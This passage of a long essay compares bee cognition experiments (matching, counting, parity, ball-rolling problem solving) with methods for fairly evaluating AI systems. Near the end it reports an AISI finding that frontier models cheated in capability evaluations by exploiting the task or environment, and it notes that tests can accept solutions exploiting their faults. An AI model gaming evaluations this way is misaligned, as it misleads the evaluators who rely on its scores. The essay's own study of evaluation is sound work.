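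where *R* is 1 if the model finds sugar and 0 if it doesn't. Sugar therefore lowers *w* by 0.01, and its absence raises *w* by 0.02. In the matching task, choosing the new picture is a mistake, so each mistake makes the model less likely to choose a new picture again. In the "difference" task, choosing the new picture brings sugar, so the model becomes more likely to do it.

The inhibitory neurons respond to total activity regardless of which cells produced it, so what the model learns with one pair of stimuli applies immediately to another. The circuit does this without top-down control, in which a higher brain region such as the prefrontal cortex directs simpler processes. Many researchers had thought that an abstract rule required such control.

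### How well the circuit fits the bees

The full model has 5,000 Kenyon cells but only six of the inhibitory neurons. Cope and colleagues simulated 360 bees with different random wiring and gave each one 60 training trials, followed by unrewarded tests with new stimuli. The simulated bees improved at about the same rate as the real ones and also transferred both rules.

When Cope and colleagues stopped the inhibitory connections from changing, transfer disappeared. The full model, with the same settings, also reproduced bees' learning curves in several simpler tasks, such as learning that one odour brings sugar. This makes it more convincing than a model built to pass a single test.

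The model could also explain the bees' apparent early bias towards the picture that doesn't match. Bees find sugar while getting used to the maze, and in the model this weakens the suppression of new pictures before training begins. In the full model, the bias stops growing after about five of these rewarded visits. An experimenter could test this by giving some bees two visits before training and others ten.

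The fit is less impressive in other respects. Cope and colleagues compare the learning curves by eye and give no overall measure of how closely they agree. They also tuned the inhibitory neurons' threshold so that only a new picture would reach it, which built the distinction between new and repeated pictures into the model.

The model also needs no visual processing, because each "picture" is a fixed group of eight active input neurons that is exactly the same whenever the picture appears. A real bee sees the sample and its match from different angles and distances, and has to recognise them as the same picture.

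Timing is another problem. Cope and colleagues argue that the repetition signal fades, which would explain why bees can match only when the delay is short. But the drop in Kenyon cell activity lasts several minutes, while bees remember the sample for about five seconds. The signal might become too weak to use long before it disappears, but the model can't show this because it applies the same reduction whatever the delay.

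### Four neurons that estimate number

A bee that inspects shapes one at a time needs much less circuitry to estimate their number than one that takes in the whole picture at once. An earlier model that processed whole pictures had 480 units, plus 50 for input. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, used these four:

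- **Brightness:** responds when the view changes between light and dark as the bee flies over a shape.
- **Recent change:** receives a strong signal from the brightness neuron, so it jumps to nearly its maximum at each change and then fades.
- **Running total:** receives a weak signal from the brightness neuron, so it builds up gradually with each change.
- **Evaluation:** subtracts the running total from the recent change, so its output falls as the bee passes more shapes.

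To choose two shapes over four, the model lands if it finishes inspecting a card while the evaluation neuron's output is above about 0.8. If the output drops below that level, the model leaves. When Vasas and Chittka gave the network the views along a real bee's flight path, it reproduced the bee's decisions to land or leave.

Vasas and Chittka also tested the network on the pictures from the 2018 experiment on zero. Nobody had recorded those bees' flights, so they assumed that a bee passed over each shape exactly once at a distance of 2 cm. Like the bees, the network did better when the two numbers were further apart. When it was set to prefer fewer shapes, it also preferred the empty card, even over two shapes, a choice the real bees had failed to make.

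The four neurons make up only the counter. Something else has to steer the bee and keep track of which shapes it has visited. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that bumblebees do inspect the items one after another.

Vasas and Chittka also set the connection strengths by hand and didn't investigate how a bee might acquire them. Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020), in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, ask how such a network could learn its connections. Their model uses one neuron, and *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* reports that the model succeeded about as often as honeybees in a simulated number task.

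### Odd and even

In *Numerosity Categorization by Parity in an Insect and Simple Neural Network*, Howard and colleagues (2022) trained 26 honeybees with cards showing one to ten shapes. Half the bees found sugar at even numbers and half at odd numbers. The correct answer alternates with each added shape, so a bee can't find it by preferring cards with more edge or finer detail.

In unrewarded tests with numbers between three and eight that the experimenters had left out of training, the "even" group chose correctly 74.6% of the time and the "odd" group 69.2%. The bees then had to choose between 11 and 12, both outside the training range. The "even" group scored 72.7% and the "odd" group 68.5%.

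Bees could have passed the test with 11 and 12 by using a shortcut. The fullest card in training had ten shapes, so whenever it appeared, the even card was the fuller one. A bee rewarded for even numbers could have learned to choose the fuller card when the cards were very full, which would lead it to choose 12. This shortcut doesn't explain the bees' success with the smaller numbers. To rule it out for 11 and 12, an experimenter could train bees with two to nine shapes, so that the fullest card is odd. Bees rewarded for even numbers should then choose 11 if they use the shortcut and 12 if they use the odd-even rule.

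Howard and colleagues also built a network of five neurons that sorts numbers into odd and even. It receives one pulse for each item, and each pulse switches its output between 0 and 1. It classified every number from 0 to 40 correctly. They chose the connections by hand, and they acknowledge having no evidence that a brain or a learning program could easily arrive at them.

The network's perfect score is a poor match for bees that are right about 70% of the time. One way to make it more realistic is to suppose that a bee sometimes misses a shape or counts it twice. Each such slip reverses the answer. If slips occur independently with probability *p* for each shape, the chance of judging a card of *n* shapes correctly is

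P(correct) = [1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ] / 2.

A bee that is right 70% of the time with 12 shapes would have a slip rate of about 3.7% per shape, so it should be right about 84% of the time with five. But the real bees did only slightly better with the smaller numbers, and the difference was not significant.

Lapses of attention could keep the scores similar, but the bees would then have to inspect the shapes even more accurately. Howard and colleagues doubt that bees can easily inspect 11 or 12 shapes without revisiting any. They think the bees more likely memorised patterns, or paired up the shapes and checked whether one was left over. Their network shows that sorting odd from even takes very little circuitry once something else has separated the items, but it doesn't yet explain how the bees did it.

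### Does a tiny model debunk an ability or explain it?

Vasas and Chittka believe their network shows that an animal can pass number tests without any concept of number. The argument for this interpretation is that experimenters use a test to distinguish subjects that have an ability from those that don't, so the test has failed if something that clearly lacks the ability passes.

MaBouDi and colleagues built the best example, a network of nine neurons. Seven respond to spatial frequency, one makes the decision, and one signals reward or punishment. The network never detects separate shapes, but after training with the 2018 pictures, it applied "more" or "fewer" to new shapes and to numbers outside the training range, and it placed the empty card at the low end. The bees' own choices in the control tests also followed non-numerical properties.

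The recalculation by Zanon and colleagues weakens this example because a bee's eye may not supply the signal the network used. A minimal model is a fair comparison only if it receives information available to the subject.

Giurfa, by contrast, welcomes Cope and colleagues' model as an account of how a bee's brain learns sameness and difference, and still describes what the bees learn as a concept. There is also a good argument for this interpretation. If finding a simple mechanism were enough to disprove an ability, then a neural explanation of human reasoning would show that people can't reason, because every ability depends on parts that don't have it. No single neuron in a person's brain understands sameness, for example.

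Like Guiraud and colleagues, Cope and colleagues question the traditional ranking of abilities, because they suggest that learning an abstract concept may need little more machinery than simple association. Researchers who study infants also separate whether an ability exists from how it works. According to *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, there is substantial evidence that young infants can represent the relation "same", but it remains open whether they do so with a symbol, as adults do.

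Which interpretation suits a model depends on whether the signal inside it corresponds to the ability that the experimenter claimed. The signal in Cope and colleagues' circuit reflects whether the bee has just seen a picture, which is a limited form of "same", so the circuit is a plausible explanation of a modest ability. The signal in the nine-neuron network reflects fine detail, which only tends to increase with number, so the network shows a flaw in the test.

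Calling one mechanism "associative" and another "cognitive" doesn't settle the matter. Voudouris (2025) argues in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology* that the distinction is a by-product of how psychologists come up with hypotheses.

### Finding a test that the model fails

To show that bees can do more than a model, an experimenter needs a task that an animal with the claimed ability would solve and the model wouldn't. Cope and colleagues' circuit relies on the same picture appearing twice. It should perform poorly when the correct option shares only a relation or a quantity with the sample, because the new picture would activate mostly different Kenyon cells.

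The bees trained by Gross and colleagues passed a test of this kind when they matched three blue dots to three yellow lemons. This is evidence that the circuit doesn't fully explain matching, but it isn't decisive. An earlier stage of the bee's brain might turn both pictures into a similar signal for number or edge length, which could then weaken with repetition.

For number, Vasas and Chittka list several predictions that could prove their network wrong. Its running total fades with time, so a bee that has to pause while inspecting a card should underestimate the number of shapes. The nine-neuron network keeps no running total, so a pause should not affect it. Vasas and Chittka also expect bees to do worse if they have to view the shapes from further away, and to fail if they have to choose the middle of three numbers.

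A bee that could reliably choose the middle number would refute this version of the four-neuron model, but it wouldn't prove that bees have a human-like concept of number. The experimenter would then have to build the next simplest model and look for a test that it fails.

### Minimal baselines for AI tests

AI evaluators could do the same before they credit a large model with generality. A minimal baseline is the score of a very simple system on the same test. That system can be a trained program, like the word-counting program that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained, or a program that the evaluator writes for a particular puzzle.

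In the test proposed earlier, a model reads facts such as "Dax is heavier than Wug" and must infer how other pairs compare. Suppose the facts compare each name only with the next one in order of weight. A simple program could add a point to a name each time it is the heavier of a pair and subtract one each time it is the lighter. The heaviest name would end up with 1 point, the lightest with −1, and all the others with 0. When asked about two names, the program would pick the one with more points and guess if they are tied.

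This program never combines two facts, but it correctly answers every question about the heaviest or lightest name. The table shows its expected score if the test has one question for each pair that the facts don't compare directly.

| Names | Inference questions | Answered without guessing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 92% |
| 7 | 15 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 36 | 15 | 71% |
| 20 | 171 | 35 | 60% |

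With five names, a large model that scores 95% barely beats a points program that scores 92%. A longer list leaves more room above the program's score. An even better measure is the model's score on only the questions where the program has to guess, because those questions require combining facts.

As with word cues in benchmarks, the program's high score doesn't prove that a model uses the same shortcut. The evaluator should also compare errors, as Cope and colleagues did with early biases. If the model makes nearly all its mistakes on the questions where the program guesses, it may be using a similar shortcut.

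Another short program could join the facts into a chain and read off the order. It would score 100% with any number of names, using the intended method. This program is like the explanatory models of bees, because it really can order the names and it shows how little machinery that ability needs, although it can't do anything else.

One small system that takes every test without redesign is a more informative baseline than a collection of such programs, each written for a different test. Even if the collection matched all of a large model's scores, that would not show that the large model lacks generality. Cope and colleagues came closer to the single-system baseline when they ran their model on other learning tasks with the same settings.

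Evaluators should report what went into a baseline as well as its size. The five-neuron network for odd and even numbers is tiny, but Howard and colleagues had already worked out the solution and wired it in. Similarly, Marshall and Barron (2024) point out in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* that bees' small brains have had hundreds of millions of years of evolution to acquire specialised structures. A useful baseline report would therefore include the number of adjustable parameters, the training examples, and any rules the designer supplied.

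## Problems the subject was never trained to solve

The honeybees in the matching, position and number experiments practised for dozens of visits before being tested on new material. In a problem-solving test, the subject doesn't practise the solution. It learns about parts of the problem, such as where food is and which objects move, and then has to find the solution itself. Such tests matter for measuring generality because a general system should also cope with kinds of task it hasn't practised.

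In the best-known test of this sort, more than a century ago, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of his chimpanzees' reach and left boxes nearby. The chimpanzees stacked the boxes and climbed up. Psychologists call this ability insight, which Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, describes as an understanding of cause and effect that doesn't depend on trial and error, copying others or previous knowledge. In June 2026, Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues published an insect version of Köhler's test, *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees*, in *Science*.

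### The ball and the flower

The arena was a clear, round chamber about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high. A bumblebee could walk in it but not fly, and couldn't touch the ceiling while standing on the floor. A blue ring on the ceiling, directly above one of four pits in the floor, served as a flower. A bee that rolled a small foam ball into that pit could climb onto the ball and reach the flower. According to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the study's public dataset, each bee had one test of at most 15 minutes.

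Prisco describes three groups of bees that had different experiences before the test. The first group found sugar at the blue flower while it was still on the floor, with the ball nearby. The experimenters then covered the flower with the ball, and the bees pushed the ball off to drink. The second group encountered the flower but never the ball, and the third group encountered neither. About 75% of the first group solved the ceiling problem, and the other two groups failed.

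Bhambore and colleagues then made the problem harder by hiding the flower.

| Experiment | What the bee faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flower on the ceiling, in view | About 75% of the first group succeeded |
| 2a | A barrier with one opening, which hid the flower from the ball's starting point | 16 of 22 succeeded (73%) |
| 3 | Two compartments that looked alike, with the flower's place hidden in one | 23 of 30 moved the ball to the correct side (77%) |

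Press accounts disagree about some of these figures. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* gives 16 of 22 in a general description of the task, which a reader could take for the first experiment. But Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*, Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* and Research4Life's *Il problem solving dei bombi* (2026) link that figure to the single barrier. NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* reports that "some 80%" of bees succeeded when barriers blocked their view, which is probably the 77% from experiment 3, rounded up.

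### Could the bees have succeeded by accident?

Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, apparently as play. Olli Loukola, the study's senior author, told NPR that bees in the first experiment might have solved the problem by chance while playing.

The risk is larger than a success rate of 75% might suggest. Suppose a bee rolls the ball about at random, and the ball is equally likely to drop into any of the four pits. If the bee can also roll it out again, the chance that it has landed in the correct pit at least once after *k* drops is

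P(success) = 1 − (3/4)ᵏ.

After five drops, this figure is 76%. A bee that was just playing with the ball could therefore do about as well in 15 minutes as the tested bees did, as long as it climbed the ball once the ball was in the right place. The failure of the other two groups doesn't rule this out, because bees that had never encountered the ball may have avoided it.

The single barrier in experiment 2a should have made accidental successes rarer. According to Smithsonian magazine, a bee had to find the flower, move the ball through a small opening, get it into the pit and climb up. The success rate hardly fell, which counts against the idea that the bees succeeded by rolling the ball at random.

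Experiment 2b compared bees that had a flower to reach with control bees that had none. According to the dataset's description, both groups had to move a ball through several compartments, and a bee succeeded if it got the ball into the last one. The more often control bees succeed, the less the other bees' success shows about pursuing a goal.

Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* reports that some bees rolled the ball with no reward present, and takes this as a sign that immediate reward was not their only motivation. That is fair, but it also suggests that the bees didn't need a goal to roll the ball.

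Experiment 3 provides the best evidence that the bees were moving the ball toward a particular place. Each bee first saw the flower above one of two compartments. The ball then appeared in the middle, where the bee could no longer see the flower, and the trial ended when the ball entered either compartment. Of the 30 bees, 23 moved the ball to the correct compartment. If they had chosen at random, at least that many would have been correct in only about one in 380 such experiments.

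Sixteen of the 23 successful bees took the ball straight to the correct side, and the other seven corrected their course on the way. Those seven may have seen or smelled something as they got closer. Excluding them makes the result weaker, but it still holds. Even if all seven bees that failed the task went straight to the wrong side, a split of 16 to 7 or better would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

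Bhambore and colleagues recorded how often each bee inspected the two compartments before moving the ball, and which one it inspected last. If a bee could see the flower on these visits, it had to remember the flower's place only while it walked back to the ball. It might also have tended to return to whichever side it had just left. The dataset can be used to check for this tendency by comparing bees that last inspected the flower's side with bees that last inspected the other.

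### Had the bees learned to move the ball?

University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". The kinds of pre-training listed in the dataset's description include one in which bees moved the ball to reach a reward. This matches Prisco's account of bees pushing the ball off the flower.

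A narrower statement in the same university release is easier to defend, namely that the experimenters had not trained the bees to move the ball under the flower. But the successful bees had learned before the test that moving this ball could lead to sugar, which is a substantial part of the solution.

In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, Nichola Raihani, who writes about animal intelligence, accepts that the later experiments are hard to dismiss and that the bees behaved intelligently. But she thinks the training step that linked moving the ball with getting food was crucial, because bees trained without it never found the solution. She concludes that the bees' success depended on this learned association and that they couldn't reason their way to the answer without it.

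Loukola explains the same failures differently. He told Prisco that bees need to get over their fear of new objects and know that blue means sugar, and that "these two things together" are enough to solve the problem. On his account, pushing the ball off the flower mattered because it showed the bees that the ball was safe.

Comparing the three groups doesn't show which explanation is right. As Prisco describes them, the bees in the second group had neither met the ball nor earned sugar by moving it, so they differed from the first group in two ways. A fourth group could separate these differences. Its bees would learn about the flower and spend as long with a loose ball as the first group did, but would never get sugar for moving it. If they solved the ceiling problem about as often as the first group, Raihani's association would not be necessary. Her explanation would look much stronger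 if they walked around the ball calmly but didn't use it.

Her association explains why a bee would handle the ball, but not where the bee took it. During training, sugar became available when the ball moved away from the flower. A bee that repeated this action would have no reason to bring the ball to a flower, let alone to one it couldn't see. This is the best argument for the paper's claim that the bees were pursuing a goal. Loukola says the bees could learn to push the ball off the flower without understanding anything, but that to use it as a ladder they had to have a goal in mind and "kind of understand the physics".

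Calling this "physics" overstates the results. Suppose a bee rolls the ball because doing so has led to a reward before, while also heading for the place where it last saw the flower. It would arrive under the flower with the ball, and could then climb the ball while trying to reach the ceiling. This bee would pass all the experiments in the table without any idea that standing on the ball would help it reach higher.

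An experimenter could test this by lowering the ceiling on one side until a standing bee could reach the flower there. A bee that uses the ball to gain height should leave it behind and walk over, while a bee with the two tendencies should often bring the ball anyway. Bhambore told Scientific American that the next step is a related test of whether bees can choose an object that works over one that doesn't.

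Research on pigeons shows how much training history can contribute to apparent insight. In *"Insight" in the pigeon* (1984), Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons Köhler's problem with a small box and a toy banana. They had separately taught the birds to push the box towards a spot on the floor, and to climb on a box and peck the banana. When the pigeons first saw the banana hanging out of reach, they looked from one object to the other, pushed the box underneath, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned to push the box, but not towards a target, pushed it around aimlessly.

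The bees had less help than the successful pigeons, because nobody had taught them to aim the ball or climb it. Bumblebees ordinarily climb over things, so they may not have needed to be taught to climb the ball. Aiming is harder to explain that way, and the evidence for aiming comes from experiment 3.

A reasonable conclusion is that bumblebees can use what they learned in one situation to do something different in another, on their first test, and can direct an object towards a place they remember. It is still unknown whether they understood why the ball was useful. The paper does not claim human-like reasoning. In a passage quoted by Research4Life, it acknowledges that the researchers could not identify a moment of insight, partly because the camera angles did not let them follow the bees' gaze or posture.

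Loukola told Courthouse News that he had expected 15% to 20% of the bees to succeed. The actual result was far higher, which may mean that bumblebees are more capable than he thought or that the task was easier. Running the random-rolling calculation with real data on how often the ball entered each pit would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### The bees that hung from the ceiling

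A few bees ignored the ball, hung upside down from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower. Bhambore described them to Scientific American as "cheating". The experimenters could not record this as a success and left it out of the paper.

It was right not to count the hanging bees as successes in a measure of whether bees use the ball, because hanging provides no evidence about ball-rolling. But the study's title is about problem-solving, and by that standard these bees may have solved the problem with less effort than the bees that were counted. Whether the same observation raises the score therefore depends on which ability the experimenter set out to measure.

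Hanging may also have been the less original solution. Bumblebees cling to drooping flowers when they forage, so hanging from the ceiling could have been something they already do outdoors, unlike standing on a ball. Without a count of the hanging bees or a description of what they did first, it's impossible to tell whether their method was new.

Experimenters can keep this information by recording whether the subject used the expected solution, used another solution, or failed. They can then decide whether the other solutions involve the ability being tested. AI evaluators need the same three categories, because a scoring program that checks only for the expected steps will count an unexpected solution as a failure. A program that checks only the final state will accept a solution that exploits a fault in the test.

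### Earlier puzzles for bumblebees

The 2026 success rate looks surprising next to earlier experiments. Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put artificial flowers under a low transparent table, and bumblebees had to pull a string to reach them. Only a small minority worked this out alone, though most learned it when trained in small steps, and others learned after watching a trained bee. Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) had bees move a ball to a marked place for sugar, a task that Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* describes as unlike anything in the species' history. Bees that had watched a demonstrator move the most distant of three balls usually moved a closer one instead, so they were not just copying. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle box solutions via social learning*, some bees opened a simple box without a demonstrator, but they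 were much less proficient than bees that had one. Bridges and colleagues (2024) then built a box that took two steps to open, with access to sugar only after the second. No bee opened it alone, even with many days to try. The experimenters had to add a temporary reward for the first step to train demonstrators. Some other bees then learned the whole sequence by watching them.

The two-step box and the ball problem both involve an action that brings no immediate reward. Bees failed to discover that action with the box in 2024 but did well with the ball in 2026, after pre-training in which moving the ball had earned them sugar. This fits Raihani's explanation, though the tasks differ in many other ways. For instance, bumblebees like to roll loose balls, while a box tab is fixed in place and does nothing interesting.

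### Animal problems in a simulated arena

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) introduced the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena with simple physics where AI researchers can run tests of this kind. The program under test, called an agent, controls a simulated animal that sees the arena from ground level and can move forwards, move backwards or turn. Coloured balls serve as food, and some areas of the floor end the trial with a penalty. An evaluator can use walls, ramps, transparent barriers, tunnels and movable blocks to reconstruct experiments from animal psychology, such as those testing whether an animal can reach food behind a transparent screen or remember food that has rolled out of sight.

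The arena was the basis for a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Competitors received the arena and its objects and could invent any training tasks, but the organisers kept the test tasks secret. The 300 tests, each in three variants, covered ten categories and ranged from fetching food in plain view to comparing quantities and using objects as tools. An agent could therefore have practised with ramps and blocks, but not on the test tasks themselves. The winning entry passed fewer than half of the tests.

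*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents on a selection of the tests. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better at taking detours, working out by elimination where food must be, and keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did poorly on the tool-use tests, which are the closest to the bees' problem.

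Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) later connected language models to the arena in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. The models could complete some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but the study still matters because it showed that general-purpose models can take these tests at all.

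An evaluator could use the arena to run the comparison that is missing from the bee study. The evaluator would train three copies of a small agent from scratch, each with a different history. One would get food by pushing a block off it. Another would find food and be free to push blocks, but pushing them would never get it food. The third would train without blocks. All three would then be tested with food on a ledge, which they could reach only by using a block as a step. Because the evaluator controls everything each agent has experienced, a difference between the first two would show what the learned link between pushing and food contributes.

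The result would apply to agents but not to bees, because a bumblebee already tends to climb, explore and roll things, while an agent trained from scratch has no such tendencies. If the second agent failed, it might be because it had never had a reason to touch a block. A bee that had never had a reason to touch a ball might play with it anyway.

### Games without instructions

Most AI tests include instructions. Even ConceptARC, where the solver has to work out a rule, provides examples of correct answers. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides neither instructions nor examples. It is a set of small games on a coloured grid. The player has to try the controls to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and use that knowledge on later, harder levels. This puts the player in a position closer to the bee's than most AI tests do, though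 the bee had already learned that the flower was worth reaching.

The score depends on how efficiently the player finishes. If people typically need *h* actions to complete a level and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is

score = (*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A low total can therefore include levels that the system did complete, but slowly.

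When the test came out, people could finish all the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the launch scores are a baseline for measuring progress but don't show what current models can do.

Counting actions would help with the bees too. A bee that rolls the ball into three wrong pits before the right one counts as one success, the same as a bee that rolls it straight there. According to the University of Oulu's release, successful bees moved in a more directed way, and the dataset includes the number of moves each bee made in the first experiment. Comparing those numbers with the numbers expected from random rolling would be more informative than the 75% alone.

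Aimless activity can also do well in games. A fairly small network won the foundation's 2025 competition on a preview version of ARC-AGI-3 by learning to predict which actions would change the picture and favouring them. This is an effective way to explore, but it requires no knowledge of the game's goal. In that respect it resembles a bee rolling a ball when there is no reward to reach. Scoring by efficiency penalises this strategy but does not rule it out.

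Experiment 2b suggests that AI evaluators could also run the system in a copy of the game where reaching the winning position has no effect, and count how often the system reaches it anyway. If it does so nearly as often as in the real game, its successes are weak evidence that it had worked out the goal.

Tests like these raise the question of how a system learns a new kind of task, as well as whether it succeeds. *PotARCin*, a paper by Beger, Yi and Mitchell accepted for the NeurIPS conference in 2026, evaluates skill acquisition in abstract reasoning tasks along several dimensions. The bee study shows why any such measure should account for what the subject already knew. Two bees with the same success rate have learned different amounts during the test if one of them already knew that moving the ball brings sugar. A language model's training data may include thousands of similar games,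 and evaluators seldom know whether it had such knowledge before the test.

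## Making the test fair to an AI system

Prior knowledge can make a subject look more capable than it is, and a test that doesn't suit the subject can hide an ability it has.

Psychologists have tested whether dogs have object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In one test, the experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs were poor at finding the treat, and early researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Voudouris and colleagues explain that later research showed the container distracted the dogs, which kept track of it instead of the treat. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

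Babies under nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the toy is still there. Many later researchers think they do know. Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the babies may forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements.

Psychologists distinguish performance from competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student may perform badly because of anxiety. They complain that AI researchers nearly always use the distinction to cast doubt on a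 model's successes and seldom apply it to failures.

### The same task through a different interface

Insect researchers fit their tests to the bee's eyes, flight and appetite. In the size experiment, bees that failed with violet stars probably couldn't see the stars' outlines, and other bees did better with blue stars. The Y-maze lets a bee hover in front of each pattern before it lands. Sugar keeps working as a reward over many visits because a forager carries it home instead of filling up.

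Using identical equipment for every species can be unfair. Moreno and colleagues suspected this when their stingless bees failed in an apparatus that honeybees could use. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argue that a test for all kinds of subject should keep the task exactly the same and adapt the interface to each subject. The interface includes how the subject receives information, how it responds, how long it has and what reward it gets. In an early trial of this idea, people and simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces. People could have worked from the raw strings of characters, but they would typically score much better with a graphical version of the same information.

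### Text codes, images and tokens

The input format an evaluator chooses can greatly change an AI system's score. On the ConceptARC grid puzzles, o3 got more than twice as many grids right from arrays of numbers as from pictures. The score from number arrays is more relevant to a claim about finding abstract rules, but the image score is the right one for a claim about solving visual puzzles as people do, because reading the picture is part of that ability.

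The text format also let o3 use a rule about the largest colour code, which someone looking at colours could not have done. An evaluator who changes the format to remove an obstacle should therefore check whether the new format has introduced an unintended cue.

Even plain text reaches a language model as tokens, which group characters that often occur together. If the system splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12. To add the two numbers, the model has to match digits that are in different positions within their groups. Writing the numbers with commas, as 1,234,567 and 89,012, lines up their groups by place value.

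Voudouris and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models did much better at arithmetic once the experimenters reduced this problem. A leading model of 2026 could probably do such sums in either format, but presenting the same problems in two formats to see whether the score changes is still a useful check for other tasks.

### Demands unrelated to the ability

A task demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the same sums into word problems changes its task demands.

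Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models on the same material using methods with higher and lower demands. In the high-demand version of the grammar test, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the low-demand version, they asked no question and counted the model as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In tests of analogies and trick questions, the model had to write out an answer in the high-demand version and assign the highest probability to the right option in the low-demand version. In a fourth test, the models had to predict the last word of a passage.

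They called the difference between the two methods the demand gap. For tests scored by accuracy, they measured it in log odds:

gap = ln[*p*ₗ / (1 − *p*ₗ)] − ln[*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ)]

Here *p*ₗ is the model's accuracy with the low-demand method and *p*ₕ its accuracy with the high-demand method. For example, a model that scores 70% and 50% has a gap of 0.85, while one that scores 90% and 85% has a gap of 0.46.

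The gap was generally larger for smaller models, although it changed little with size in several tests of the Pythia family. The relationship with size was statistically significant in every test except the trick questions. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, the low-demand methods also revealed its abilities earlier in training.

Guessing could explain part of the pattern in the analogy test. A model that can't solve analogies will sometimes assign the highest probability to the right option but will rarely write out the right digits, so it can have a large gap between the two methods without any hidden ability. The grammar test is better evidence because guessing would score 50% with either method, but the relationship with size was only just significant in that test (*p* = 0.046).

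Those models are now old and small, but the problem still appears in newer work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues from the same year on a false-belief test, in which the model must predict what someone will do when they don't know the facts have changed. A base model, trained only to predict text, may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

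Evaluators can't use this method on models whose developers don't release the necessary probabilities, and Hu and Frank had to leave such models out. The method also suits short answers better than long problems, because the probability a model assigns to an answer before any working may be a poor predictor of what it would conclude after an hour of work.

Limiting how much processing a model can do before it answers may hide its competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat its internal processing many times before answering. In one test, someone putting glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big", and the model had to fill the gap. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. An evaluator can allow more processing until the score stops rising. Too little processing is then no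 longer a good explanation for the remaining failures.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair if only one side gets help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

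### What replaces hunger

A subject can also fail because it has no reason to try. An animal that ignores a mark on its body in the mirror test may recognise itself but not care about the mark. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that a tester can use what a subject wants to direct it to the task, but must first find out what that is by watching if they don't already know.

A clear instruction motivates a language model much as sugar motivates a bee, because training has already made the model likely to attempt what it is asked to do. But a motivated model can score highly without using the intended ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations by exploiting a task or its environment instead of solving it. The instruction had motivated the models to finish the task, much as a bee seeking sugar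 will find the right feeder by any available means, including touching the tube.

Low motivation is easier to notice in bees than in models. An unmotivated bee stops coming, as many did in the filming study, but a model will usually return an answer however little work went into it. To check for this, an evaluator could mix in easy questions in the same format. If the model fails those too, its failures on the hard ones are weak evidence about its ability.

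### What the subject has seen before

Experimenters can raise bumblebees indoors and know nearly everything the bees have encountered. They know much less about a honeybee that has foraged outside for a week. It is harder still to know what a leading language model has encountered, because its training data include much of the written record. The disagreement over the ball-rolling bees shows that even a short training history can leave a success open to different interpretations.

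Test questions may appear in the training data, which Mitchell says seems to happen fairly often. Removing exact copies would still leave similar questions the system could learn from.

Training history can also lower scores. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was a sequence of words less likely to have appeared in its training data, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. An evaluator who invents strange material to avoid familiar questions may therefore unintentionally make the test harder. One remedy is to use strange material in the questions but have the model answer in ordinary words.

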